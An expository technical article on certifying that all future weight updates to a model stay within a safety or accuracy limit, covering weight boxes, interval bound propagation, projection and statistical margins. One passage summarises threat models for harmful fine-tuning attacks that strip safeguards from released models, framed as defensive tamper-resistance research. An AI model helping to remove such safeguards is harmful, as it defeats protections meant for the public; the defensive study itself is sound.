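# Certifying a range of future model updates instead of a single checkpoint

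## What it means to certify a range of updates

Certifying a range of model updates means showing, before anyone makes them, that every version of an AI model they could produce will meet a stated safety requirement. In ordinary safety testing, a developer tests one fixed version of a model and reports the results. Models in use keep changing after the test, so it is unclear how much of the evidence still applies to later versions.

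### Weights, checkpoints and updates

A neural network consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and an update is any later change to them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. Customers can often do it without seeing the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes interfaces that let customers upload examples and use the altered model while the company keeps its weights secret.

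LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that reduces the number of trainable parameters. The trainer learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weight matrix, instead of adjusting every entry. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 change has about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of nearly 17 million. The low rank limits how many directions the change can take but not how large it can be, so an assessor who knows only that a developer used LoRA can infer little about how far the model has moved.

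In continual learning, a developer trains one model on a sequence of tasks or batches of data, and the model can lose old skills as it learns new ones. Patches are small updates to a model already in service that fix a reported fault or reflect changes in the world. Users may not notice them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept deepseek-chat, the name outside software uses to call its model, for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

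Suppose a provider runs a classifier that flags hate speech in users' posts. Slang changes, so the provider plans to patch the classifier every month by training it on newly labelled posts. In January, the provider tests the classifier and finds an acceptable error rate. A client about to sign a one-year contract also wants to know whether the error rate will be acceptable in June's version.

### Why a test covers one checkpoint

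A test result comes from running particular weights on particular inputs, and changing the weights changes the function that produces the answers. Small changes often do little because a network's output varies continuously with its weights, so a sufficiently small change cannot overturn a confident answer. But the classifier turns a continuous score into a yes or a no at some cut-off, and posts that score near the cut-off flip easily. How small a change must be to preserve a confident answer depends on the network, and the January test did not measure it.

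Some researchers state this limit explicitly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tests several commercial models through their public interfaces, restricts its findings to "the versions queried during the study". The documentation checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a warning that safety properties do not automatically pass to derived models. Even so, evaluators often test safety only on the original model, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues observe in *TamperBench* (2026).

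Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats the argument from a test to a use as a chain of links, and holds that an update reopens only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. The provider can keep its definition of hate speech, its reference labels and its scoring rules, but it needs new evidence for claims about what the classifier outputs once the model has changed materially. Reynolds argues that even if models are replaced too quickly for anyone to gather that evidence, the old evidence does not apply by default.

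Certifying a range of updates means guaranteeing that they are safe before they are made. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, distinguishes this from checking safety after an update. Retesting after every patch gives an answer only once the patch exists. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) adds that retesting is often impractical because of the computing required, the delay, and old data that the developer can no longer access.

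### The claim in symbols

With slight relabelling, the definition that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use reads:

for every θ′ in U:  E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ,  with (x, y) drawn from P

Here θ (theta) is the current list of weights, and θ′ is a possible updated list. U is the update range, the set of all updated models that the claim should cover. An input x is a post, and y is its correct label. P is the mix of posts and labels on which the provider promises good behaviour. The specification φ (phi) scores how badly a model does on one example, so lower is better. If φ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. E takes the average of φ over P, and the tolerance δ (delta) is the highest acceptable average. With δ at 0.05, the claim is that every classifier in U mislabels at most 5% of posts from P.

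The claim bounds the error of the worst model in the range, but only as an average over posts. A patched classifier could misclassify every post in a rare dialect and still pass, if that dialect made up under 5 percent of the mix and the classifier got the rest right. A provider who cares about the dialect has to write it into φ or make a separate claim for it. P is also fixed, so if June's posts look quite different from January's, a valid certificate still bounds the error on January's mix, which may no longer be what the client wants to know.

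Nobody knows P exactly, so the provider estimates the average from examples held out of training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues account for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. For scores between 0 and 1, N held-out examples and an accepted failure chance β, the worst average on the sample must be below δ by at least √(ln(1/β) / 2N). With 10,000 posts and β at 1 percent, that margin is about 0.015, so to certify a 5 percent error rate, the provider must prove a rate of 3.5 percent on the sample. With 500 posts, the margin is 0.068, which exceeds the 5 percent tolerance, so this method cannot certify anything at that tolerance. One margin covers the entire range, provided the provider fixed U before drawing the sample, because the inequality applies to the worst model in U only if the sample did not influence which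 model that is.

### Three ways to draw the range

Everything now hangs on U, and researchers define it in quite different ways.

The most direct way to define the range U is by weights. U is then a region around the current model, most simply a box in which each weight can vary within a fixed interval. For example, a weight of 0.40 may go anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. It doesn't matter how the new weights were produced. If a patch would move that weight to 0.52, the provider sets it to 0.45 instead. This operation, called projection, moves a proposed set of weights to the nearest point in the allowed region. A connected region around the model in which every point meets the specification is called a locally invariant domain. All twelve monthly patches can share one such box if each stays inside it. If February's patch adds a new duty, such as a second language, the provider must also find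 a region for that duty and keep later patches where the two regions overlap.

U can also be defined as everything that a given training procedure could produce from a given set of possible datasets. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) start from one actual dataset and suppose that someone alters up to n examples within set bounds, removes up to n, or swaps up to n for arbitrary new ones. The weights that could result form the reachable set. Their guarantee assumes the same starting weights, order of examples and training settings, such as the learning rate. The exact set is too complicated to compute for all but the simplest models, so they compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. Any property that holds across the larger set also holds across the reachable set. They call a method sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, but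 a sound method may still fail to prove some true properties.

This suits a provider that already has this month's posts and suspects that 50 of the labels are wrong. It is less useful for planning for June, since June's posts do not exist yet. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) measures such ranges by a radius, the number of a dataset's n examples that someone may replace. If the provider knew only a dataset's size, it would need a radius of n to cover that dataset, which would allow every example to be replaced with anything.

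U can also be defined by an actor, as every update that someone with a given budget could make. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) models an attacker who trains a released model on harmful data until the money runs out. The model has what the paper calls strong resistance if its harmfulness never passes the defender's threshold, however long the training lasts. It has weak resistance if its harmfulness passes the threshold only after some minimum number of steps, ideally more than the attacker can afford. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gives the attacker full access to the weights and a limit such as 500 fine-tuning steps. It excludes attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because they could build a model without safeguards anyway. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the attacker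 also chooses the training settings, which Sosnin and colleagues hold fixed.

Experimental researchers study such ranges under the name tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards in the process.

Which definition fits depends largely on who controls the updates. Our provider can project its own patches into a box and keep to a fixed training procedure. If it gives the weights to clients, it can't impose either limit on their updates, so only the actor's range describes what may happen.

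### What a useful certificate needs

The property has to hold throughout U, which is easy to arrange if U contains only January's checkpoint. The certificate is then valid as long as January's classifier meets the tolerance, but it allows no patches. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the same point about an update procedure that never changes anything.

So U must also contain updates worth making. The size of U is a poor guide to this, because U can be wide in directions that don't help with new slang and narrow in directions that do. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes a related condition called trainability, under which harmless fine-tuning should still work in about as many steps as before. It treats this condition as optional, since a model that resisted all training would still stop attackers, but it warns that people with harmless purposes would then have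 a reason to undo the defence. Every model added to U could break the claim, and a looser δ allows a larger U.

Someone must also be able to check that the shipped model lies in U, the certified set. If U is a box, anyone who holds the weights can check that each one falls within its interval. If U is defined by a training process, the checker also needs a trustworthy record of the data, their order, the starting point and the settings. If U is defined by what an actor could do with limited resources, the checker would have to know how much of those resources a stranger used.

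Clients and regulators often cannot inspect the weights. Abraham and Bucknall describe a mechanism that already partly works. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can later confirm that the same model is running. Because a hash identifies a single checkpoint, someone trusted would still have to confirm that the weights behind a new hash fall inside U when a range is certified.

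*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an accepted update in the configuration that users will get, because memory, tool policies and workflows can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Similarly, if the classifier's provider lowers the cut-off for flagging a post from 0.5 to 0.3, the proven error rate no longer applies, even though every weight is still in its interval. The certificate therefore has to fix such settings or include them in U.

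### Changed weights and changed inputs

Older work certifies networks against changed inputs. An opponent may alter the post x, perhaps by swapping letters so that a slur goes undetected, and the proof shows that a network with fixed weights gives the same answer for every permitted alteration. The update claim instead covers changes to the weights, with posts drawn unaltered from P.

A guarantee against altered inputs doesn't imply one against altered weights, or vice versa. Consider a network with a single weight w and output w·x. Changing the input by up to ε changes the output by up to |w|ε, and changing the weight by up to r changes it by up to |x|r. A tiny w therefore limits the effect of altered inputs but not of altered weights. If both change, the output can change by up to |w|ε + |x|r + εr, and the last term appears in neither separate bound. *FullCert* (2024), a method that certifies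 training and use together, has to handle this product of two ranges in every linear layer. A client who hears that a classifier is "certified robust" needs to know whether the provider varied the inputs or the weights.

### What the classifier's provider would have to show

A proof over weights would have to show that the error on the agreed mix of posts stays at or below 5 percent for all weights in the box. The provider would have to test separately whether a patch confined to the box can learn the new slang. A proof over the training process would have to cover every dataset the provider might plausibly have in a given month, and the provider would then have to use the starting weights, data order and training settings that the proof assumed.

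In an experiment, by contrast, the provider makes some updates and tests the results. Each trial examines one point in U, so any conclusion about untried updates is an inference. Reynolds's rule that the unit held out for testing must match the claim applies here. Twelve trial patches scored on 10,000 posts each give only twelve observations about patches, however precise each patch's score is. The trial patches must also resemble future ones. An attacker's updates won't resemble them, because attackers look for the worst point in the range, so the experimenter must search for that point too and show that the search was serious.

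A regulator who approves changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration can for medical devices, would need a description of the permitted patches precise enough to determine whether the June patch is one of them, and tests that would detect a bad patch. A provider that instead retests each month only has to show that the June checkpoint passes and is the one it ships, but it cannot show either in January.

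## Proofs that cover a whole region of weights

The hate-speech provider wants to promise in January that June's classifier will mislabel at most 5 percent of posts. In December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues published a method for making such promises. It finds a region of weights around the current model where every model meets the limit, and keeps the model inside that region through every later patch.

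### From a safe procedure to a safe region

The method starts with the procedure that produces updates. An update mechanism M takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′, and returns a change to add to the weights. M is δ-safe if

for every dataset D′:  E[ φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ] ≤ δ

"Every dataset" is a strong condition because it includes mislabelled posts, posts written to ruin the classifier, and no posts at all. An empty dataset leaves the model unchanged, so January's model must already meet the tolerance. The definition doesn't cover how well the updated model does its new job, because nobody can guarantee that a model will learn something useful from arbitrary data.

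Nobody can check that inequality separately for every dataset, but a locally invariant domain (LID), the connected safe region introduced earlier, makes this unnecessary. If T is a LID around θ and M only returns models in T, then M is δ-safe, because the dataset can affect only which model M returns from T. The rest of the method consists of finding a good T and keeping M's output inside it.

To leave room for patches, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the maximal LID:

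maximise size(T),  subject to  E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

A large region is useful because, if a region T lies inside a larger region T*, the best model in T* for a new task is at least as good as the best one in T. This argument works only when one region contains the other.

The exact problem is intractable, so the method simplifies it in three ways. It considers only boxes, in which each weight has its own interval. It replaces the average over all posts with an average over a sample. And it replaces the error of the worst model in the box with an upper bound that a computer can calculate. The box and the upper bound may make the region smaller than it needs to be, but every model in it still meets the limit on the sample. Sampling is more dangerous and needs a correction, because a region that is safe on the sampled posts could be unsafe on the rest.

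### Bounding every model in a box at once

Take a classifier with a single unit. The input is (1, 2), the weights are (0.5, 0.75) and the bias, a constant added at the end, is −1. The score is 0.5·1 + 0.75·2 − 1 = 1, and the classifier flags the post because the score is positive. Now let both weights and the bias each move by up to r. The score is lowest when all three fall as far as they can:

(0.5 − r)·1 + (0.75 − r)·2 + (−1 − r) = 1 − 4r

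So for any r below 0.25, every model in the box flags this post. One line of arithmetic covers infinitely many models. The bound is exact, because the model at that corner of the box scores 1 − 4r.

The 4 is the sum of the absolute inputs, 1 + 2, plus 1 for the bias. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proved the general version for networks without biases. If each weight in the last layer moves by at most ε, the lead of one class over another shrinks by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute inputs to that layer. The factor is 2 because one class's score can fall while the other's rises. For a change in an earlier layer, the bound is also multiplied by the sizes of the later weight matrices, so the same ε can allow a much larger drop in the lead when the change is near the input.

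A network with several layers needs interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. The post itself is fixed, but after the first layer its representation is already a range, because the first layer's weights were ranges. The second layer therefore multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. Write the weights as a matrix of midpoints A with half-widths R, and the incoming values as midpoints B with half-widths S. The bounds on the product are then

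lower = AB − |A|S − R|B| − RS

upper = AB + |A|S + R|B| + RS

The last term also appeared earlier, when an input and a weight changed together. The formula uses four matrix products where an ordinary network needs one, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say it takes at most four times as much computation as a normal pass. It gives up a little accuracy for speed. For example, if two numbers each lie between 0 and 2, their product lies between 0 and 4, but the formula returns −2 to 4. Multiplying the endpoints in all four combinations would give the exact range for that single product.

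The method then applies the activation function, which the network uses to transform each unit's value. If the function never falls as its input rises, the method can apply it to the lower and upper bounds separately. This works for ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A function that dips somewhere needs extra care, because its lowest value may lie between the two bounds.

The method produces a range for each label's score at the output. For the worst case, it gives the correct label the lowest score in its range and every other label the highest score in its range. If the correct label still scores highest, every model in the box labels that post correctly. Counting the posts where it doesn't gives an upper bound on the sample error of every model in the box.

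That count can be pessimistic even when the bounds for each post are exact. Suppose one model in the box gets only the first of two posts wrong, another gets only the second wrong, and no model gets both wrong. The worst error rate in the box is 50 percent, but the method uses the worst model for each post separately, so it gives 100 percent.

### Why the bounds come out loose

IBP loses more precision in how it treats quantities that move together. Suppose a first layer computes h = w·x, with w = x = 1, and two later units each copy h. The output is the first copy minus the second, plus 1. Only w may change, by up to r. The copies cancel for every value of w, so the output is always exactly 1.

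IBP stores a separate range for each copy, from 1 − r to 1 + r, without recording that the copies are the same number. To find the lowest difference, it takes the lowest value of the first copy and the highest value of the second, a combination that no model in the box can produce. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r on the output. The output is positive for any r, but IBP proves this only for r below 0.5.

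*BARRIER* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen information, uses the term "wrapping effect" for the general problem, in which repeated interval calculations discard the dependencies between variables and the bounds get progressively looser. The example is typical of real networks, because every layer mixes the same earlier values in different proportions.

Some shapes, such as zonotopes, keep track of the dependencies. A zonotope describes each quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns. Both copies of h would then be 1 + r·e, with the same unknown e between −1 and 1, and subtracting one from the other would cancel e. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for zonotopes in their framework but work out the calculation for boxes, which are more practical. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes IBP as differentiable and quick to compute,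 and zonotopes and similar shapes as tighter but slower. Speed matters because the search for a good box recalculates the bound hundreds of times, and the search uses derivatives to determine which intervals to widen.

### Growing the box

The search has two aims that pull against each other: a big box and a low error bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine them in a Lagrangian, a standard device for optimising one quantity while limiting another:

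L(α, λ) = size(α) + λ · (δ − bound(α))

Here α lists the lower and upper ends of all the intervals, and bound(α) is IBP's upper bound on the average score for the box they describe. Widening an interval adds to the size, but it also raises the error bound, and the objective subtracts λ for each unit of that increase.

The search alternates between moving α in the direction that increases L and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the bound is above δ, which increases the penalty on width, and lowers λ if the bound is below δ, though never below zero. (The update rules in the paper have the opposite signs, which would suit the same formula multiplied by −1.) A further step keeps the original weights inside the box.

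Suppose the two weights and the bias of the one-unit classifier have separate half-widths r₁, r₂ and r₃. The lowest score is then 1 − r₁ − 2r₂ − r₃, so the post keeps its flag as long as r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃ stays below 1. Anisimov and colleagues, in their version of the method for reinforcement learning, measure the box's size by the sum of the logarithms of its half-widths. Maximising that sum also maximises the box's volume. When r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃ is at its limit of 1, the best choice is r₁ = 1/3, r₂ = 1/6 and r₃ = 1/3, with a Lagrange multiplier λ of 3. The second weight's half-width is half that of the others because its input is twice as large. This box has about 19 percent more volume than one with a half-width of 0.25 for all three.

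The best box depends heavily on how the provider measures size. If the provider added up the half-widths, the best solution would set r₂ to zero and use the whole allowance for the first weight and the bias. That box has a larger total width, but it freezes the second weight, which the next patch might need to change.

When accuracy is the specification, the search has no gradient to follow, because accuracy changes in jumps as posts cross the cut-off. During the search, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use soft accuracy, the average probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Soft accuracy varies smoothly but can mislead. A two-label classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on half the posts and 0.45 on the other half has a soft accuracy of 0.70, yet it gets half the posts wrong.

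Once the box is final, the method therefore certifies it separately by calculating the worst-case bound again with the true specification. Only this last calculation has to be correct. The alternating steps can overshoot, and a provider could even guess the box, because only a box that passes this check is certified.

Anisimov and colleagues found a direct way to get from the soft score to the hard one for models that choose between safe and unsafe actions. If a state has m safe actions and the model gives them a combined probability above m/(1 + m), its most probable action must be safe. With one safe action, the threshold is one half. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so a box built on it may leave out some safe models. In their example, a model gives the one safe action a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions 0.1875 each, so it would choose the safe action but fail the test.

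### InterContiNet shrank the box instead

Anisimov and colleagues trace certified regions of weights to earlier work on Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over weights in place of a single set. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, applied weight intervals to updates with a method called InterContiNet. The method addresses forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task may lose the first. Existing remedies mostly penalised changes to important weights but did not rule them out.

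InterContiNet trains each task in two stages. In the first, it trains the midpoints of the weight intervals normally and keeps the half-widths fixed. From the second task on, a formula keeps each midpoint inside the previous task's interval. In the second stage, it freezes the midpoints, sets each half-width to the largest value that fits inside the old interval, and shrinks the half-widths by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. It stops when the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's current accuracy. In one experiment, the model was 95.3 percent accurate after its first task and the fraction was 95 percent, so the guaranteed accuracy on that task throughout later training was about 90.5 percent. Each task's intervals lie inside the previous task's, so any model with weights in the newest intervals also satisfies the guarantees for all earlier tasks.

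Wołczyk and colleagues couldn't include batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values inside a network using running averages from the data. Those averages affect the outputs, but they aren't weights and nobody can predict how they will change. One remedy they suggest is to freeze the averages after the first task. The hate-speech provider would face the same problem with any number in its model that changes during use and has no interval of its own.

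Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe one step inside InterContiNet as effectively a LID computation. Their main objection is that it stops at the first box that meets the threshold instead of searching for the largest. They also report that it is numerically unstable, citing published step sizes that range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Their own method explicitly maximises the region's size and computes the region separately from training. It can therefore start from any finished model, including one that somebody else trained, whereas InterContiNet builds its boxes as part of its own training procedure.

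*InTAct* (2025), a later method, puts intervals around a layer's inputs on old tasks instead of around the weights. It bounds how far the layer's output can drift across that input region when the weights change, which leaves the weights free to move a long way in directions that don't affect old inputs. But *InTAct* uses the bound to regularise each update during training, so it doesn't produce a region of weights that a provider could certify once and stay within for months.

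### Keeping a patch inside the box

Once the provider has a certified box, it can train the patch however it likes and then project the result into the box by clipping each weight to its interval. For the one-unit classifier with r = 0.2, suppose the patched weights are (0.3, 0.2) and the bias is −0.9, which would lower the score to −0.2 and remove the flag. The box's lower limit for the second weight is 0.55, so projection raises that weight from 0.2 to 0.55 and leaves the first weight and the bias unchanged. The score becomes 0.3 + 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.5, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 0.2.

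The guarantee holds as long as the final weights lie in the region, even if they aren't the nearest point in it, so an approximate projection is enough for more awkward shapes. A single projection at the end of training would also be enough, but in their continual-learning procedure, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project during training. This gives the patch a better chance of working, because when one weight reaches its limit, the next training steps can adjust others to compensate. Anisimov and colleagues project after every step so that every intermediate version is safe too, which is useful if a system learns while in service.

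The provider can also keep several boxes. The method saves the current box at regular intervals during the search, because in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests the boxes that left the most room for the next task often appeared well before the largest ones. When a patch arrives, the provider can use the nearest box, or try each and keep the one in which the patched model does best on the new data. All the boxes contain the original model, so their union is connected, and if each box has a valid certificate, the union is also a LID, though no longer a box.

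### Several tasks, old data and a glimpse of new data

When the provider adds a second language in February, it trains the patch inside January's box and then calculates a second box around the patched model for errors on posts in the new language. Later patches have to stay in the overlap of the two boxes. If January's interval for some weight runs from 0.35 to 0.45 and February's from 0.38 to 0.52, later patches must keep that weight between 0.38 and 0.45.

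Finding the overlap of two boxes takes almost no computation, which was one of Wołczyk and colleagues' main reasons for choosing boxes. February's model lies in January's box because the provider put it there, and it lies in its own box by construction, so the two boxes always share at least that model. The process can still fail if training inside January's box never produces a model good enough at the new language, because there is then no February box to calculate. Each new task can only shrink the region available for patches or leave it unchanged.

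The region can grow if the provider keeps some old posts. The provider can use this replay data to calculate a new region around the current model that meets January's limit on January's posts and February's limit on February's. The new region doesn't have to lie inside the old overlap, and because it is centred on the current weights, it may extend in directions that the old boxes blocked. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recalculate only when a model trained inside the existing region misses a target accuracy on the new task. They then draw 200 stored examples per task and continue training in the new region.

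If the provider already has a few posts in the language it plans to add, it can use these look-ahead data to estimate which weights the new task will depend on. One estimate is Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predictions change when a weight changes slightly. Another is synaptic intelligence, which measures how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss during training. The search can then freeze the weights that matter little for the new language and use the whole error allowance on the others. Without look-ahead posts, the provider can use a cruder method and freeze the weights that matter most to the current task, hoping that the next task depends on different ones.

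A bad guess about future needs can't make the certificate false, because the box still has to pass the same final check. But the box would leave too little room for some weights that later updates need to change, and more room than necessary for others.

### From sampled posts to all posts

The bounds so far cover errors on posts the provider has, but the promise to the client is about the whole mix, P. The Hoeffding margin accounts for the difference. For 10,000 held-out posts and 99 percent confidence, it was about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose IBP proves that 9,660 of the 10,000 posts keep their correct label throughout the box. Then no model in the box gets more than 3.4 percent of the sample wrong, and the provider can promise a true error rate below 5 percent, with just under 0.1 points to spare.

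Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write this correction for the average score of one updated model, but the box contains infinitely many models. An inequality that fails 1 percent of the time for each model could fail for at least one of them nearly every time. So the earlier claim that one margin covers the whole range needs an argument.

The claim holds if the provider adds the margin to the worst-case bound. Nobody knows which model in the box has the highest true error rate, but that depends only on the box and the mix of posts, not on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to that model as it would to any model fixed in advance. With 99 percent confidence, its true error is at most 1.5 points above its error on the sample, which can't exceed IBP's bound because that bound holds for every model in the box. Every other model in the box has a true error no higher than this one's,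 so the same margin covers them all.

The argument fails if the sample helped to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues themselves describe an extreme case, in which the region is calculated from a single test example. The search can widen the box until the prediction for that example is about to flip, so the region may be huge and almost meaningless. With 10,000 examples the effect is weaker, but the search still widens the box until the bound on those particular examples reaches the limit.

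They say to calculate the region on data held out from training, but their published pseudocode uses the same task data for both. Wołczyk and colleagues also calculate their guarantees on the training set, and list this as a limitation. A careful provider would use one set of posts to shape the box and a second, previously unused set to calculate the final certificate.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, which shares two authors with the LID paper, handles this explicitly in a related problem. It fixes the regions of weights before anyone looks at the validation data, calculates a worst-case quantity for each validation example, and applies a statistical bound to the average. With several regions, it divides the permitted chance of failure among them. The hate-speech provider would have to do the same with its saved boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' language experiments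 were set to run 700 search steps and save a box every 20, which makes 35 boxes. Testing all 35 on the same 10,000 posts raises the margin from 1.5 to about 2.0 points.

That paper also uses a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, an empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the scores vary. Scores vary little when nearly all of them are zero, so for the sample with a 3.4 percent worst-case error, the margin for a single box falls from 1.5 points to about 0.7. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention Chebyshev's inequality for cases where only the variance is known, but it gives a much wider margin, 5 points at the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1.

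Replay has the small-sample problem, since the Hoeffding margin with 200 old posts is 10.7 points. That may be enough posts to shape a new region, but the certificate requires a larger set.

Once a box has a valid certificate, the provider no longer has to keep the held-out posts out of training. It can train the February patch on them, because the guarantee covers every model in the box, including any produced by training on those posts. After the posts have been used for training, they can't be used to certify the next box.

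The inequalities also require the posts to be independent draws from P, so the provider can't fill the sample with cases someone picked out as interesting. The scores must have known limits, as error rates do. For a measure with no upper limit, such as the usual training loss, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cut off values beyond a chosen maximum, and the certificate then covers the trimmed measure.

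Sampling is unnecessary when someone can list every case that matters. Anisimov and colleagues work with small grid worlds, where a program can list every position in which some move is dangerous. Their certificate requires a safe choice at each of those positions, so it needs no margin or confidence level. The provider has no such list of all the posts its users might write.

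## What the weight-region proofs have achieved and what limits them

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their boxes on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and the sentiment of short texts in several languages. The certificate covered a whole network only in the digit tests. In the other tests, it covered a small classifier on top of a larger model whose weights had to stay fixed.

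### Digits and photographs

Split-MNIST, a common test of continual learning, divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks. In this experiment, each task paired one odd digit with one even digit. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one ordinary layer. After each task, the researchers calculated a box and kept later training inside the overlap of all the boxes so far. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different pairs of digits.

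Every continual-learning method did well when the model was told which task an image belonged to and only had to choose between two digits. Without that information, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, whether the model had to tell odd digits from even ones or choose among all the digits seen so far. The certified models did about as well as established methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet also offers a guarantee, but its intervals tended to collapse, which left little room for later tasks. With 15,000 stored examples, the certified method was more accurate than A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old examples, at choosing among all the digits.

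For Split-CIFAR10, which uses small colour photographs, the researchers trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the first task. They then froze it and certified only the classifier applied to its output. Over 15 runs, the certified method was consistently more accurate than the others at telling animals from vehicles. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved in practice, as is usual for a worst-case bound.

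### A linear layer on a frozen language model

The next experiments come closest to the hate-speech provider's problem. They use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from five language models, including one of OpenAI's. The researchers trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to recognise toxic comments in the public Jigsaw collection. They certified a box for that layer, then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech collections.

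The certificates guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy on Jigsaw. On the new collections, the constrained updates sometimes lost a little accuracy and sometimes matched or beat an uncertified baseline. A similar experiment started from English sentiment classification and moved to other languages. With three of the embedding models, the results were close to those of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that penalises changes to important weights.

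No weight inside a foundation model changes, and none of the certified classifiers generates text, although the paper presents this as fine-tuning foundation models. The single layer also removes the main difficulty. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers and each label's score has its own weights, so IBP gives exact score ranges for each post. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the embedding model, so success with a very large one is no evidence that the method could certify changes to its internal weights.

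The provider could still use this design by freezing an embedding model and patching only the layer on top. That layer can learn new slang if the embeddings already distinguish hateful uses from harmless ones. The certificate would lapse if the company behind the embedding model changed it, because every post would then have a different embedding.

### Room for the next task, and what it costs

The look-ahead experiments measured how much a few examples of the next task help. They used two Split-MNIST tasks and 15 random seeds, and the model had to choose among all the digits it had seen. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20, worse than guessing between the two new digits, because the model was overconfident about the first task's digits.

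When the search used look-ahead examples to choose which 82.5 percent of the weights to freeze, average accuracy rose to 0.73. At 50 percent it was about 0.36, and at 95 percent it fell below 0.1 because too few weights could change. The researchers tried seven shares, of which 82.5 percent did best, and results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18. But 80 and 85 percent also gave about 0.65, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact setting. Without look-ahead examples, which the provider wouldn't have in January for June's slang, the best result was 0.39.

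The most useful boxes appeared early, although in one search the box was still growing after 1,000 steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search mainly widens the ranges of weights that have little effect on the output, since these can be widened easily, and leaves the most influential weights almost fixed.

Running time is a smaller problem. On two Split-MNIST tasks, the full procedure took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training and 70 for InterContiNet. Calculating the box took only 13 of the 27 seconds added to plain training, although the paper attributes most of the overhead to it. Much of the rest probably comes from projection during training, which must be repeated for every patch.

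### Why early layers freeze

IBP's bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. For example, if each unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in random order, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so values stay about the same size from layer to layer. IBP assumes the worst combination of inputs, in which the terms don't cancel. If each input is uncertain by s, IBP therefore treats the output as uncertain by up to 100 × 0.1 × s, or 10s.

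Three such layers multiply the uncertainty by a thousand. A weight in the first of four layers therefore needs an interval about a thousand times narrower than a weight in the last layer to have the same effect on the final bound. ReLU stops some of this growth when a unit is certain to stay at zero. But the uncertainty grows faster in wider layers. With 4,096 inputs per unit and weights scaled to match, each layer multiplies it by 64.

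Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of sufficiently deep networks to be effectively frozen. A certificate that nominally covers the whole network may then allow little more change to the weights than one that covers only the last few layers. Anisimov and colleagues note that methods with tighter bounds, such as the CROWN family, could replace IBP but would require more computation.

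### Exact checking is hard even for narrow boxes

Better bounds can help, but Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that it is very hard in general to check exactly whether every network in a box of weights keeps its output within a required range. For ReLU networks, this problem is ∀ℝ-complete ("for all reals"), meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real values of its variables. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for that, and most experts doubt that one exists.

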